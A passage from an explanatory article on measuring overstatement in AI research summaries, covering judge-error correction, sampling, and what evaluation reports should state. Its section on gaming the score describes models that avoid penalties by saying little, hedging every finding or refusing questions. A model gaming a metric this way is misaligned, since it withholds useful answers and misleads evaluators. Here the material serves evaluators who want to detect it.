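Suppose people label a sample and find that the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the judge flags 24% of claims, the estimated share of overstated claims is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.14 / 0.70, which is 20%. In a test of 1,000 claims, 200 would be overstated. The judge would flag 160 of those and 80 of the other 800, or 240 in total.

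The correction is only as reliable as the labelled sample. If the 90% specificity came from 100 faithful claims, the true value could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. With sensitivity fixed, the corrected rate would range from about 11% to 25%. The formula can also give a negative rate. A judge with 90% specificity is expected to flag 10% of claims even when none are overstated, so if it flags only 8%, the result is best read as too low to distinguish from zero.

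A test with an imperfect judge also needs more topics. Dividing by 0.70 makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide, so keeping the original margin takes about twice as many topics. A sample sized for a perfect judge may give an inconclusive result.

People should label some of the claims the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only flagged claims can reveal false alarms but not missed overstatements.

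### Why the share of correct flags changes

In SmoothScore's check, an annotator confirmed 62% of the conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more. Multiplying every system's flagged rate by 0.62 would be a mistake. The next table applies the invented judge, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to 1,000 claims from each of three models.

| Truly overstated | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Flagged rate | Flags that are correct |
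|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 13.5% | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 24% | 67% |
| 600 | 480 | 40 | 52% | 92% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. Most of its flags are wrong for the most careful model because that model makes many faithful claims that the judge can misjudge and few overstatements for it to find. An evaluator who applied the middle row's 67% to the other two rows would estimate rates of 9% and 35%, when the true rates are 5% and 60%.

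On its largest dataset, SmoothScore flagged 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. Because these rates are so far apart, the share of correct flags is probably higher for Gemini. The 62% figure is also uncertain because it comes from one annotator, and the two annotators often disagreed near the threshold.

Uncorrected rates can also make real differences look smaller. The third model in the table overstates 12 times as many claims as the first, but the judge flags only about four times as many.

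Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one sample to another. Sheth and colleagues used the same judge model to assess whether news summaries in eight languages were faithful. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 77.9% in Spanish to 54.7% in Amharic, and guessing would give 50%. An evaluator who validated the judge only in Spanish would learn little about its accuracy in Amharic.

A judge that makes more mistakes on obscure topics could create a false effect of obscurity. Suppose a model overstates 20% of its claims on both well-known and obscure topics, and the judge catches 80% of the overstated claims in each group. If the judge also wrongly flags 10% of the other claims about well-known topics and 20% of those about obscure ones, it will flag 24% of all claims about well-known topics and 32% of those about obscure topics, although the true rates are equal. People therefore need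 to label enough claims in each group to estimate the judge's error rates separately.

### How a model can game the score

A model can avoid overstatement by saying very little. If it writes only that researchers studied 24 hives on an island, it can't exaggerate the result. It can also add "may possibly" to every finding, or describe findings too vaguely to make a definite claim, as in "the treatment has been linked to bee health". An invented comparison shows which measures detect such answers.

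| Measure | Informative model | Model that says little | Model that hedges everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that are too strong | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Claims that are too weak | 10% | 5% | 70% |
| Main findings stated | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A test that reported only the first row would rank the informative model last. The rate of weak claims shows which model hedges everything, and checking answers against a list of findings that a good answer should contain shows which one says little. The evaluator should write that list from the source before seeing any answers, and give credit only if the answer states who or what the researchers studied and what they found. The vague sentence about bee health would also get no credit under this rule.

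The number of claims is a simpler check. For the same 222 clinical questions, GPT-5.4 mini made 433 claims and GLM-5.2 made 724. In HalluHard's legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same hallucination rate at low and high reasoning effort (46.2% and 44.8%). But the high setting produced 1,454 claims for checking instead of 1,184, or about 800 supported claims instead of 640, so the extra effort achieved more than the rate alone would suggest.

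Fan and colleagues' limit of five claims per answer is only a partial defence, because a model could still write five safe claims and stop.

Claim selection can also hide gaming. HalluHard's instructions for legal claims exclude hedging and expressions of uncertainty, and Zhang and colleagues' filter removes refusals and sentences that only hedge. These exclusions are reasonable when testing whether sources support the claims, but in a test of overstatement they would let a model refuse half the questions without affecting its overstatement rate. Evaluators should count refusals separately and keep hedged findings in the sample.

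When full documents and careful instructions reduced overstatement, Singha Roy and colleagues checked whether the reports had improved only by becoming much shorter. The new reports were actually 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals, though they contained about 10% fewer main conclusions. This check can't rule out needless hedging, which makes reports longer. The researchers also used expert-written lists of what a good report should cover, but in a separate experiment on revised reports. Scoring the more careful reports against those lists would show whether they had lost useful content.

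### What a report should state

A single run can mislead even with a perfect judge. Zhang and colleagues had every model answer the same questions three times. Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims was 37.1% in the first run, 43.4% in the second and 43.2% in the third. Their main results use the first run, so a reader who saw only those would underestimate the model.

The margin of error should reflect the number of topics rather than the number of claims. To calculate it, the evaluator can draw topics at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original, and then recalculate the result. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If the evaluator also draws a new sample of the human labels each time, the range accounts for the judge's errors too.

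The table gives an example of what a report could state, with invented results.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Topics | 150 obscure and 150 well-known topics, matched by type of study, with page views and text counts for each |
| Sources | One dated document per topic, in full; none unreadable |
| Definition of overstatement | More certain, broader, more causal, larger or more precise than the source; new details counted separately |
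| Model | Version, date, prompt, temperature, search access and number of runs |
| Judge | Model and prompt; 400 claims per group labelled blind; 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups |
| Obscure topics | 26% of claims too strong, 8% too weak |
| Well-known topics | 14% too strong, 10% too weak |
| Coverage | Main findings stated for 88% of obscure and 91% of well-known topics; refusals listed |
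| Uncertainty | Overstatement 12 points higher on obscure topics, with a 95% range of 1 to 23 points, including judge error |

The report should give the rates in each direction separately, along with the flagged rates before correction, so that readers can see how much the correction changed them. If the evaluator publishes every claim with its source passage, the judge's verdict and any human label, other researchers can apply a stricter definition or a better judge without rerunning the test.
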